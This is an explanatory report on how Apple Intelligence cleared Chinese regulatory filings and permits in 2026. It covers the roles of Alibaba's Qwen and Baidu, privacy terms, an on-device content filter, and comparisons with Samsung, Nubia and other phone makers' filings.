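*刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), reports that the iPhone's network access permits list separate filing numbers for Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image-generating model. Alibaba's models therefore did not depend on Apple's July filing. Constantin's remark that the regulator "cleared the setup" in July is too broad, since Apple's filing covered only part of it.

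### How far Apple's China model is Apple's own

爱范儿 reports that Apple developed the on-device models itself and customised them for mainland China, and that they belong to the Apple Foundation Models, the family it uses elsewhere. Reuters' sources described a model that Apple trained with Alibaba's "support". These accounts are compatible, but nobody has explained what the support consisted of.

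Alibaba might have supplied computing power, Chinese training text or advice on the official tests. It might also have let Apple train its model on Qwen's answers or adapt a version of Qwen. In those last two cases, Wang's term "backbone" would be more accurate than Apple's press release suggests, though Apple could still say it had built the model.

Apple already uses the phrase "Apple's models" loosely, since it presents the newest Apple Foundation Models as its own although it built them with Google. Apple and Alibaba have not disclosed the financial terms of their partnership, so readers cannot use the size of a payment to estimate how much Alibaba contributed.

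For the filing, the answer matters less, because Apple's Shanghai subsidiary is responsible for the service whoever helped to train the model.

### The division of work

Chinese testers got access to the features on 4 November, in the first developer beta of iOS 27.3. Their accounts and the October announcements give this division:

| Task | Model or service | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing objects from photos | Apple's | On the phone |
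| Live Translation | Apple's | On the phone |
| Basic rewriting of text | Apple's | On the phone |
| Harder questions to Siri, including questions about photos and PDFs | Qwen | Online |
| Composing new text or pictures in Writing Tools | Qwen | Online |
| "Ask" in Visual Intelligence | Qwen | Online |
| "Search" in Visual Intelligence | Baidu, by default | Online |

As 极果 pointed out, Apple did not explain which steps within each feature use Qwen, or where it processes all the data. Mail summaries and custom emoji presumably use Apple's models, given the general statement in the press release.

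It is also unclear whether Apple runs its own servers for these features in China. 爱范儿 describes only two layers, Apple's models on the phone and Qwen online. MacDailyNews writes that cloud requests go to local Chinese servers instead of Private Cloud Compute, but gives no source. Both accounts would fit a filing limited to on-device services.

### A rewrite that stays on the phone

Suppose a project manager in Chengdu wants to soften an impatient message. Her iPhone must first download up to 7 gigabytes of models and other data, according to PChome电脑之家's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026). She then selects the text, opens Writing Tools and chooses the "friendly" tone, and Apple's China model rewrites the message on the phone.

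The text can stay on the phone throughout. 爱范儿 reports that Apple says it neither stores nor can access the personal data used in these local features. Qwen is an optional extension, so the manager should not need a Qwen account.

爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a hands-on test of the beta, tried this with a message demanding a proposal that was due on Friday and still missing on Monday. The result sounded stiff even in the friendly tone. Live Translation did better, with a delay of less than a second in everyday conversation. Each language requires a download of about 2 gigabytes.

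Other details from the tests suggest that much of the processing happens on the phone. 爱范儿 warned that photo search and notification summaries might not work properly for a day or two, because the phone first had to build an index. DoNews' *一文看清楚* (2026) reported that an iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably hot during continuous use at room temperature. An unfinished beta can also make a phone hot, so the heat is only weak evidence.

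The manager could do much the same job with "Qwen Compose" (千问创作), another option in Writing Tools. DoNews gives the example of an employee who asks it to turn a blunt complaint about an impossible workload into a tactful report to the boss. Alibaba's model does this rewrite, so the complaint goes to Alibaba. Users who want to keep a text on the phone therefore have to check which option they choose.

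### A question about a photo that goes to Qwen

Later the manager asks Siri to explain a diagram in a photo. Siri can pass questions about photos, PDFs and presentations to Qwen, but she has to turn on the extension and agree first. She also has to sign in with a Qwen account or through her Apple account. If she uses her Apple account, she can hide her email address from Alibaba.

Siri then sends the question and the photo to Alibaba, and Qwen's answer appears on the user's screen. When 爱范儿's tester asked for a four-day itinerary for Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan, the answer took seven or eight seconds and was thin. The tester found it much worse than what Qwen's own app would give. If the user refuses to involve Qwen, Siri leaves the question unanswered and does not try Apple's own model.

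Users can also ask questions through Visual Intelligence by holding down the camera button, pointing the phone at something and tapping "Ask". DoNews suggests photographing an English menu and asking which dishes would suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.

DoNews found that Siri could take users out of Apple's software and into Alibaba's Qwen app for shopping, parcels and travel plans. The app connects to services such as the online marketplace Taobao and the courier SF Express. Alibaba's ordinary terms for the app presumably apply once it opens.

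爱范儿 reported, citing unnamed sources, that the extension uses several Qwen models and that Alibaba will keep updating them. The same question might therefore get a different answer months later, even if Apple has changed nothing on the phone.

### What Alibaba receives and what it may do with it

Alibaba said in October that it would not use requests or answers to train its models, and that users could choose what information to share. Apple had set out a similar rule in August in a Chinese support guide for Mac users. Baptista reported for Reuters that the guide barred Alibaba from using submitted material to train or improve its models.

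MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) reported that Apple withdrew that guide less than a day after Reuters spotted it. The guide covered only Macs, for which Apple still lacks clearance. It remains useful evidence because Alibaba repeated the promise about training when the companies announced the iPhone launch.

Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* covers the equivalent extension outside China and is the closest official parallel for the remaining details. ChatGPT is off by default. When a user turns it on and sends a request, OpenAI receives the request and any attachments, along with limited details such as the time zone, country, device type and language. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on an approximate location. The Chinese extension may work the same way, but Apple makes no promises about Qwen on that page.

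The two extensions appear to differ in whether they require an account. People can use ChatGPT without one, in which case OpenAI must not train on their requests, or store them unless the law requires it. If they sign in, OpenAI's policies apply, and the company may keep a log and use it for training. The Chinese extension requires users to sign in. Alibaba's promise on training is therefore stricter than OpenAI's policy for people with accounts, but Chinese users seem to lack the more private option for storage.

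Alibaba evidently stores requests from users who sign in with a Qwen account, because they can look them up later in the Qwen app. The retention period is not documented. Even if a user's email address were hidden, Alibaba could still connect all the requests made through the same account.

The link to an account also matters legally, because providers must report illegal use they discover. Alibaba receives every question sent to Qwen and knows which account sent it, whereas Apple sees little or nothing of text rewritten on a user's phone. Someone writing something sensitive is therefore safer using Apple's part of the system than Alibaba's.

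Apple's promises about Private Cloud Compute don't cover Qwen, so its users have to take Alibaba's word.

According to 爱范儿, a phone bought in mainland China keeps the Chinese features wherever its owner travels. A phone bought elsewhere gets them in mainland China if it uses a mainland Apple account or no account. If a tourist with a phone bought in Shanghai asks Siri a difficult question in Paris, Qwen would therefore still answer it.

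### Baidu's part

Baidu was once Apple's main candidate in China, but its documented role is now small. On 15 July, a Baidu representative confirmed to the *South China Morning Post* that the company was working with Apple on AI features, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). ChannelNews noted at the time that neither company had explained how Baidu would share the work with Alibaba.

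Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Baidu would handle all of Visual Intelligence as well as search features. In the beta, Baidu handles only part of Visual Intelligence. "Ask" uses Qwen, and "Search" uses Baidu by default to find similar pictures online. The foreign version uses Google's image search for this, so using Baidu solves one of the problems the press identified before the launch.

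Users can also choose another search service. 爱范儿's tester could choose Dewu, an installed shopping app that found similar products on sale, or Guitar Wiz, a little-known app for looking up guitar chords. Apple seems to let any developer connect an app this way, which makes Baidu the default among several providers.

The iPhone's permits, as 爱范儿 describes them, include no filing number for a Baidu model. That would make sense if Baidu only finds existing pictures, since the filing requirement applies to services that generate content. Baidu may do other work for Apple that the companies have not made public. It is also unclear what Baidu may keep of the pictures it receives, which could affect the privacy of someone who points the camera at a letter or a child.

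### The content filter

According to BGR's summary of a February 2025 Bloomberg report, Alibaba would "censor and filter AI output" to meet the Chinese government's requirements. iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* predicted that Alibaba would handle censorship along with the tasks that OpenAI performs elsewhere. The difference between these descriptions matters because filtering Qwen's answers would be an ordinary part of Alibaba's service, while filtering everything would give Alibaba influence over what Apple's own model can produce.

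The best evidence of a filter on the phone is text in the fifth test version of iOS 27, which TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reported in August. The text refers to a required "security mechanism" from a local company that the phone downloads and updates automatically. Requests stay on the device, and neither Apple nor the local company receives them. Apple collects some information anonymously and shares it in aggregate, but it is unclear with whom.

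MacDailyNews called this mechanism a content filter in December, again without a source, though TechNode had not called it that. It is still a good interpretation, because the mechanism resembles the security module that the technical standard requires on phones, and keyword updates would explain the automatic downloads.

The local company might be Alibaba, as the 2025 reports suggest, but the text in the beta does not name it. If the company maintains the list of blocked terms, it could change what an iPhone won't write without an iOS update. Apple may check each change to the list first, but it has not described a procedure for doing so.

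The filing's 90% test applies to a model's unfiltered answers, so Apple would have risked failing it if it had only put Alibaba's filter on top of its ordinary foreign model. This may be one reason Apple trained a separate model for China, though neither company has confirmed it.

The filter's strictness is unknown. 爱范儿 and DoNews wrote about holidays, menus and photo editing, and did not report any politically sensitive requests. A useful test would put the same banned phrase through a local rewrite and through Qwen, with the phone first online and then offline. If only the local rewrite failed, the component on the phone would probably be the cause.

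### Whether Apple is the first foreign company with its own model in China

In its summary of the Reuters report, ChinaTechNews wrote that Apple could become the first foreign company allowed to operate its own AI model in China. This claim makes sense only for services open to the public, because a model that a company keeps for its own staff needs no filing.

Even then, Apple may share the distinction with Samsung, another foreign company, whose on-device service has the same filing date as Apple's. That depends on whether Samsung's service contains a model of Samsung's own. The CAC's list does not show this, because it gives the services and the companies that filed them, but not the developers of the models.

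The earlier Mercedes-Benz filing does not count against the claim, because that assistant uses Douyin's AI. Whether the claim holds for Apple depends on how much of its China model came from Alibaba, and it would be much weaker if the model was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The public evidence supports only the wording "one of the first."

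## The six other phone services filed on the same day

Samsung and five Chinese phone makers completed their filings on 8 July 2026, the same day as Apple. All six had already sold phones with AI features in China, while Apple was still waiting to offer any. Comparing them with Apple helps show which obstacles every phone maker faced and which only Apple faced.

### The seven entries

The services and phone brands below come from 凤凰网科技's *二代豆包手机和苹果AI手机都来了，7款端侧大模型获备案* (2026), which copied them from the CAC's table. The shares of Chinese smartphone shipments come from the market research firm IDC (2026).

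| Phones | Service | Maker's share, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 华为小艺AI大模型 (Huawei Xiaoyi AI model) | 22.6% |
| Apple | Apple智能 (Apple Intelligence) | 18.1% |
| Oppo | AndesGPT大模型 (AndesGPT model) | 16.0% |
| vivo | vivo蓝心端侧大模型 (vivo BlueLM on-device model) | 16.0% |
| Xiaomi | 小米澎湃AI (Xiaomi HyperAI) | 12.4% |
| ZTE | 努比亚豆包手机大模型 (Nubia Doubao phone model) | 0.3% |
| Samsung | 盖乐世AI (Galaxy AI) | 0.1% |

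Together these makers accounted for about 85% of shipments. Honor, with 11.3%, was the only large maker missing.

Chinese news reports gave less detail about the filers. 李 named Apple's Shanghai subsidiary but identified the other companies only by brand. ITBear科技资讯's *7款手机AI智能体完成备案，三星努比亚新机将至，AI手机体验升级在望* (2026) says Samsung and Apple completed their filings by working with local service providers. This is misleading in Apple's case, because its own subsidiary made the filing.

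Samsung and Xiaomi, like Apple, filed under product names that don't identify a model. 陈 and colleagues reported that when the *Beijing News* asked Xiaomi about the filing, the company talked about MiMo, its own family of models. It did not explain whether HyperAI runs on MiMo.

The reports also disagree about the seventh company. Caixin named Nubia, and MLex named ZTE. The CAC's table supports both names, because it lists a service with Nubia's name for ZTE phones. Nubia is a ZTE brand, and Ni Fei runs both ZTE's device division and Nubia Technology, according to 凤凰网科技's *努比亚完成智能体大模型备案 二代豆包手机首搭* (2026). This explains why the reports gave different names, but not which company is legally responsible for the service.

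### How rivals sold AI phones before the filing

AI phones were common in China well before July. In April 2025, the research institute CCID published a report on the AI phone industry, *人工智能手机产业研究报告* (2025). A year later, Ma (2026), in *AI making mark on global phone market*, cited figures from the research firm Canalys showing that AI phones made up more than 53% of Chinese smartphone shipments in the first quarter of 2026. If Canalys counts phones by hardware capability, that figure would include iPhones on which Apple was still blocking its AI features. Even so, Merits & Tree was late in describing the July filings as the point when on-device AI moved from demonstrations to real use.

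For features that ran on a server, the makers could comply either by using a model they had filed themselves or by registering a feature that called someone else's. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reports that companies had completed 439 filings and 233 registrations by 30 June 2025, so both routes were in regular use a year before the phone notice. Samsung, which used Baidu's Ernie, is the best-documented example among the six. The name of vivo's service suggests a similar history, since vivo would have little reason to call the model "on-device" unless it had another version that ran elsewhere.

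It is harder to explain how the makers could offer features that ran on the phone. The Interim Measures never exempted such features, so the makers could not have relied on a gap in the rules. But the CAC had no separate list for phones and perhaps no settled way of testing them. A maker might have treated the small model on its phones as a version of a larger model it had already filed, and officials might have accepted this. No company or official has confirmed this.

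The CAC does not seem to have regarded Huawei, the market leader, as an offender. On 6 July, when it announced the first results of its campaign against unfiled AI products and other abuses, it cited Huawei's app-store check on filings as an example of how platforms were meeting their responsibilities, according to Merits & Tree's summary. Huawei completed its own on-device filing two days later. The CAC probably would not have commended Huawei for checking other developers' filings if it thought Huawei's own phones were breaking the same rule.

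The campaign may still have encouraged the phone makers to file. It began three months before all seven finished filing, and Oppo described its filing as adapting to the state's requirements for large models. This description is consistent with officials having asked for a new kind of filing, but Oppo did not mention such a request.

### Phones already in use

The filing seems to have changed little for people who already owned a Chinese phone with AI features. The CAC listed brands rather than models or software versions, so it did not distinguish phones sold before 8 July from those sold later. Neither Oppo nor Xiaomi told the *Beijing News* that it would add or remove anything on existing phones.

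手机之家's *网信部门公示7款手机端侧生成式人工智能备案，三星盖乐世AI上榜* (2026) reports that the duty to display filing details extends to device interfaces. One visible change may therefore be a line of text showing those details. A software update could add the filing number to a settings page on phones people already own.

The July list did more than bring older products into compliance, as at least two of the filings were also useful for phones not yet on sale. Nubia was about to present the first phone to use its filed model, and Samsung planned to launch three folding phones on 22 July, two weeks after its filing.

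Honor's absence from the list also suggests that a maker could keep selling phones without an entry. ITBear科技资讯 noted that nobody had given a reason for the absence. Honor had used Baidu's Ernie in its phones since at least January 2025, and it shipped about one in nine of the phones sold in China in the quarter before the notice. Its on-device service, YOYO Claw, appeared on the CAC's second phone list ten weeks later (魏 and 鲁, 2026, *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列*). The other two services on that list came from StepFun, an AI company that had just entered the phone business, and Xiaomi, which filed "miclaw" weeks after HyperAI. Xiaomi's second entry shows that makers file services individually, so one filing does not cover everything a brand may add later.

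For iPhone owners the filing mattered much more, since they still had none of Apple's AI features.

### Samsung's route in China

Samsung is the closest comparison to Apple because it is the only other foreign company on the July list. It began offering AI features in China much earlier by using a Chinese company's model.

Samsung China and Baidu's cloud business formed a partnership in January 2024, five months before Apple announced Apple Intelligence. IT之家's *三星“盖乐世AI”通过大模型服务备案，消息称合作方为百度智能云* (2026), citing the newspaper 科创板日报, reports that Baidu's Ernie supported a note-taking assistant and a feature that lets users search for something on the screen by circling it. It adds that Samsung built Baidu's document analysis and AI search into its voice assistant, Bixby.

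A Samsung owner in China could circle a handbag in a photo and look it up, using a feature that relied at least partly on Baidu's technology. This arrangement was close to the easy route that a CAC official had reportedly recommended to foreign phone makers. Samsung probably needed only to register its features, though the reports do not mention a registration.

Samsung's on-device model may come from another Chinese company. On the day of the CAC's notice, 第一财经's *面壁智能与三星达成合作，MiniCPM系列端侧模型将搭载于三星手机上市* (2026) reported that several Samsung flagship phones would use MiniCPM, a family of small models from the Beijing company ModelBest. ModelBest grew out of a research laboratory at Tsinghua University. Merits & Tree notes that one of ModelBest's recent models has only a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model that small is much easier to fit on a phone.

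Baidu and ModelBest were both named as Samsung's partner within a day of the notice. The two reports are compatible because Baidu's Ernie can answer requests over the internet while ModelBest's MiniCPM works on the phone. ModelBest seems the more relevant partner for the July filing, which was for an on-device service. 第一财经 reported the filing and the ModelBest deal together but did not confirm that Samsung had filed MiniCPM. If it had, Apple has a better claim than Samsung to be the first foreign phone maker with its own model in China.

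Samsung offered AI features on its phones in China for about two and a half years before the July filing, which is good evidence that foreign ownership alone did not keep such features out. Apple had tried to work with Baidu too, before it settled on Alibaba. But Apple also planned to run its own models on the phone, and a registration for another company's model would not have covered those.

The comparison with Samsung is less useful for judging political pressure. Samsung accounted for 0.1% of Chinese phone shipments in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.4% a year earlier, while Apple had 18.1%. Delaying Samsung's features would have given officials almost no leverage over a foreign government, and Chinese rivals had little to fear from those features. South Korea, unlike the United States, was also not in a trade war with China.

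### Nubia's Doubao phone

Nubia's service is the most unusual of the six. Its phone is built around Doubao, ByteDance's family of AI models and products, and is meant to act for its owner as well as answer questions. For example, it is supposed to open the relevant apps and book a restaurant, while an ordinary assistant might only suggest one.

The first version went on sale in December 2025. According to 凤凰网科技, Nubia sold it as a limited engineering prototype, the M153, for 3,499 yuan, and all 30,000 units sold in a day. The software read the screen and operated apps much as a person would, so it did not need each app's developer to provide a connection. WeChat, Taobao and other apps blocked it within 24 hours. ITBear科技资讯 attributes the phone's limited distribution to a change in market strategy, but the blocking is a more specific explanation and was probably related to that change.

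The objections came from app companies and concerned a kind of risk that the filing's content tests don't measure. A model can refuse every banned question and still send money to the wrong person or open a private chat without permission. The standard behind the filing lists 31 content risks, none of which covers operating another company's app. No report describes a special review for Nubia, and the CAC put its service on the same list as the others, under the same regulation and with the same date.

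The names suggest that Nubia's phone may depend on two filings, one for the phone maker's model and another for Doubao Phone Assistant, which Beijing listed separately. The iPhone also depends on separate filings for Apple Intelligence and Qwen.

Nubia sold the M153, which contained an on-device model, to the public seven months before the July 2026 filing. The technical standard's section on devices had been in force for a month when the phone went on sale. Apple, which had reportedly applied ten months before the sale, was still waiting for approval.

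### Equal or unequal treatment

The shared date is strong evidence that the CAC finished the seven cases together, since seven companies with different products and partners are very unlikely to complete their reviews on the same day by chance. Ding Shaojiang, the analyst quoted by 陈 and colleagues, saw the simultaneous filings as a sign that the regulator treated foreign and domestic brands alike. That fairly describes the last step, but the date shows only when the reviews ended, and the CAC could have treated the companies quite differently before then.

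The second phone list is some further evidence that a general gap in the procedure held up Apple's filing. The CAC published no separate phone list for almost three years, then published two within ten weeks, which would make sense if officials had just settled how to handle these services. StepFun, which unveiled its first phone on 13 July, was on the second list. The evidence would be much stronger if the new makers' application dates showed that their reviews in the summer of 2026 were short, since Apple's took 17 months.

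The delay in approving on-device models was a minor inconvenience for Apple's rivals, but Apple alone had to keep its features off the market while it waited. Much of that difference came from Apple's own choices. Samsung had built its features on a Chinese model from the start, and the Chinese makers could use models they had developed for the domestic market. Apple had nothing comparable to offer in the meantime.

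The M153 is the best evidence for unequal treatment. If the lack of a settled procedure kept on-device models off the market, it should have stopped Nubia too. Officials may have tolerated the phone because Nubia sold only a small batch of prototypes, because they thought one of ByteDance's earlier filings covered the model, or because they were more lenient with a domestic company. Only the last explanation would mean Apple faced a stricter standard because it was foreign, and Samsung's long presence in the market is evidence against it.

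The general gap is therefore a good explanation for when Apple's filing finished, and Apple's design explains much of why the wait hurt it more than its rivals. Neither explanation rules out the special review of American deals that the *Financial Times* reported in June 2025. Apple is the only American company among the seven, so the list can't show whether Beijing would have treated another one the same way.

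## The clearances Apple still needed after July 2026

After completing the July filing, Apple still needed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to update the permits for its phones, and then had to test the software in public, before it could offer Apple Intelligence in mainland China. The features were still missing there when Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September, almost ten weeks after it completed the filing.

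| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | CAC | Completed filing | iPhones |
| 2 September | Ministry | Trial permit, without AI models | iPhone Duo |
| 29 September | Ministry | Renewed permits, with AI models | iPhone 15 Pro and later |
| 31 October | Apple | Announcement of the launch | iPhones |
| 4 November | Apple | First developer beta of iOS 27.3 | iPhones |
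| 9 November | Shanghai office of the CAC | Notice of an extended filing | Tablets and laptops |
| 1 December | Apple | Third beta | iPhones |
| December (planned) | Apple | Public release of iOS 27.3 | iPhones |

### The permits of 29 September

The ministry issues a network access permit for each model of phone. Unlike the filing, the permit is a licence in name as well as in effect, since its Chinese title includes *xuke* ("licence"). It came more than two months after newspapers reported in July that Apple had received a licence, and from a different agency than the one they named.

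The ministry renewed the permits on 29 September, and the *South China Morning Post* reported on them in mid-October. The ministry published the updated records on 14 October, according to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (于, 2026). The records now included filing numbers for three models: Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's Qwen and Alibaba's image generator, Tongyi Wanxiang.

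于 describes all three as "newly filed", which can't be right. Qwen's number ends in 20230901 and Tongyi Wanxiang's in 202410090024, so Alibaba had probably started both filings years earlier. Only their appearance in the iPhone's records was new. Tongyi Wanxiang's number has the same format as Apple's, a plausible date followed by four digits. This makes it more likely that Apple's number contains the date 16 June 2025.

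凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026) reported that the renewals covered the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and later models, including the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo. The ministry did not update the permits for the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which can't run Apple Intelligence.

### Why a software change needed a permit

News reports on the renewals describe what changed in the records but don't cite a rule that required the changes. Still, the pattern of renewals is fairly good evidence that the ministry treats the AI models on a phone as part of what it permits. The iPhone 15 Pro, which had been on sale since 2023 with unchanged hardware, got a renewed permit on the same day as phones that were just weeks old. Only phones that couldn't run the new software were left out.

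The iPhone Duo's permit history supports the same conclusion. 金融界's *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证，新增Apple智能、通义万象、通义千问大模型备案编号* (2026), a brief that the site labels as AI-generated, reports that the phone received a trial permit on 2 September and a renewed one on 29 September. Replacing a trial permit may be routine, but that wouldn't explain why the ministry renewed the older phones' permits too.

The numbers were still missing on 2 September, when Apple's filing was already eight weeks old, and the reason is unclear. Apple may not have asked to add them yet, or the ministry may not have been ready. The ministry may therefore not be responsible for all of the 76 days between the CAC's notice and the renewed permits.

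*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* describes the July step as an initial clearance, with another needed for a consumer launch. The permits are the only further clearance for iPhones that has become public. Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, said in an interview on 15 October that Apple Intelligence had approval for the Chinese market. He did not distinguish between the two agencies.

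### From the announcement to the beta

Cook also said that a test version would arrive later in October. Apple announced it on 31 October (30 October in the United States) in a press release on its Chinese website, and released it to developers slightly late, on 4 November. MacRumors pointed out that this would probably be 3 November for American developers, which explains why reports give different dates for the release.

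This developer beta is good evidence that Apple considered the iPhone's clearances complete, although a beta needs no announcement from a regulator. After the accidental release in March, Apple had good reason not to offer the features in mainland China too early, even as a test.

### Tablets and laptops

On 9 November, the Shanghai office of the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence had added two "scenarios", Apple tablets and Apple laptops. English-language reports again called this a registration. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), citing Reuters, also described the July step as "an earlier iPhone registration".

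In the notice, which 新浪网 carried, the office wrote that the two additions had "completed filing" (已完成备案). The notice's next paragraph mentions registration as a separate procedure, so a translator who was skimming could easily have confused the two.

Apple seems to have extended its existing filing instead of starting a new one. The office described new scenarios for the same service, and 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) gives no filing number other than the one from July. 凤凰网科技 names the same Shanghai subsidiary as the filer. The notice doesn't show whether the national CAC reviewed the extension or left it to Shanghai.

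The office listed phones, tablets and laptops, although 快科技's headline promised AI for the "Mac". Read literally, the list excludes desktop computers such as the iMac and the Mac mini, as well as the Vision Pro headset. The office may have used "laptops" loosely for all Macs, but it probably chose the word on purpose, since it listed each type of device separately.

More than three weeks later, MacDailyNews still wrote that support for the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro would follow once Apple had separate regulatory approvals. Apple had said much the same in October, when, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), it announced that other platforms would get the features after the necessary approvals. MacDailyNews's December report most likely repeats that statement without taking the Shanghai notice into account.

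The iPad and the MacBook now have the filing. MacDailyNews may still be right about the Vision Pro and desktop Macs. It could also be right about iPads that connect to mobile networks, since they may need updated permits from the ministry, as the iPhones did. The reported renewals of 29 September cover only iPhones.

EconoTimes noted that Apple has not announced a launch date for tablets or laptops. 快科技 speculated that they might get the features at the same time as the iPhone because Apple had already been through the process once, but Apple's plan for December mentions only iPhones.

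### What the December release includes

Apple is bringing most of the older features to China. The list below combines the October announcement with reports on the beta.

| Area | Features |
|---|---|
| Writing | Rewriting, proofreading and summarising; composing with Qwen |
| Translation | Live Translation in Messages, FaceTime and phone calls, and face to face through some AirPods |
| Photos | Clean Up, searches in everyday language, films made from the user's pictures |
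| Mail | Summaries, suggested replies, priority messages |
| Notifications | Summaries, priority notifications, a mode that reduces interruptions |
| Recordings | Summaries of transcribed calls and voice notes |
| Camera | Visual Intelligence |
| Emoji | Genmoji, in its older version |
| Siri | Typed requests, better understanding of follow-up questions, optional answers from Qwen |

Siri AI, the separate Siri app, Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji are missing, along with the other features Apple introduced in June 2026.

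*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from before the beta, also predicted that text generation would be limited. In the beta, though, users can ask Qwen to write something from scratch. Bloomberg may have meant that Apple's own model would not do this, which it doesn't do outside China either.

### Who can use it

Apple Intelligence requires the same iPhone models in China as elsewhere. Constantin reports that both the phone and Siri must be set to English or simplified Chinese. A user whose phone is set to traditional Chinese would have to change the setting first.

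Phones sold in mainland China qualify. Their model numbers end in "CH/A", according to MacDailyNews. A phone bought elsewhere also qualifies while it is in mainland China, unless it uses a foreign Apple account.

### Why Siri AI is missing

In June, Apple attributed Siri AI's absence from mainland China to regulatory requirements, and the July filing did not change this. Constantin noted that Siri AI gained five languages in late October but remained unavailable in mainland China.

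Apple did not name the requirements, but the product's design suggests some. The July filing covers an on-device service, whereas Siri AI uses new models and some of the new features run on Apple's servers. A Chinese version of Siri AI would therefore probably need new content tests and either a different server arrangement or models small enough to run on the phone.

This makes it hard to separate regulatory from product reasons. Apple could presumably train another model for China and file it, as it did for the older features, but that would take time even if officials raised no objections.

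### Why Image Playground is missing

Apple's June statement covers the new Image Playground but doesn't explain why Chinese users can't have the older version. TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected the app to be absent, but gives no reason.

Officials are unlikely to object to AI-generated pictures in general, because they have accepted an Alibaba image model and at least one of Apple's image features. The ministry's records for the iPhone include the Alibaba model, Tongyi Wanxiang, and the December release includes Apple's Genmoji.

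A product reason seems more likely for the older version. Apple may not want to maintain an app in China that it has replaced elsewhere. The reason may also be partly regulatory, if Apple decided that full-size pictures of any subject would be much harder to get through the content tests than emoji. Neither explanation has a source.

Chinese users briefly had Image Playground during the accidental release in March. The official version doesn't include it, which supports Apple's account that the March software was meant for other regions, though Apple could also have dropped the app later.

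### The release and the length of the wait

Apple released the third beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December, two weeks after the second. 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) reported that the final version was due that month. The final version was still not out on 2 December, when MacDailyNews described the launch as scheduled.

The Chinese features could still be late for reasons unrelated to China. iOS 27.3 also adds vertical tabs to Safari, a redesigned Health app and face unlocking on the folded iPhone Duo. A serious fault in any of these could delay the whole update.

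If Apple keeps to its schedule, the public release will come about 20 to 24 weeks after the 15 July notice. The renewed permits, the last known clearance for iPhones, came 11 weeks after the notice. Apple's preparations and testing account for the remaining 9 to 13 weeks, roughly half of the wait.

The delay did not visibly damage Apple's business. 金融界's *苹果国行Apple智能开放测试，计划12月随iOS 27.3正式版推出* (2026) reported that the company's sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, grew 21% in the July–September quarter. Sales might have grown faster with the AI features, but customers evidently still bought iPhones without them.

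### Whether later updates need fresh clearance

Some updates to the AI models in Apple Intelligence will need Chinese government approval, but the threshold is unclear. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* states that Apple must get approval for ongoing updates, a claim that probably comes from the Bloomberg report it summarises. The article doesn't specify which agency would approve the updates, how long approval would take or whether small corrections would need it.

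Taken literally, the requirement would be difficult to carry out, because officials could hardly review every weekly change to the keyword list in advance. Alibaba would be responsible, under its own filing, for any clearance that updates to Qwen needed.

A new on-device model is much more likely to need review. If Apple replaced its China model with one from the newer generation, the test results behind the July filing would be for a model no longer on the phone. Apple would probably have to repeat the tests and submit the results before releasing the update, which could leave Chinese users with older models than people elsewhere.

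New hardware can require another regulatory step even when the AI model stays the same. Apple had to extend its filing before it could offer the service on tablets and laptops. Future iPhones should fall under the existing filing, since it covers Apple phones in general, but each new iPhone model will need a network access permit. Apple could avoid another renewal like the iPhone Duo's by having the ministry include the AI models' filing numbers in the permit from the start.
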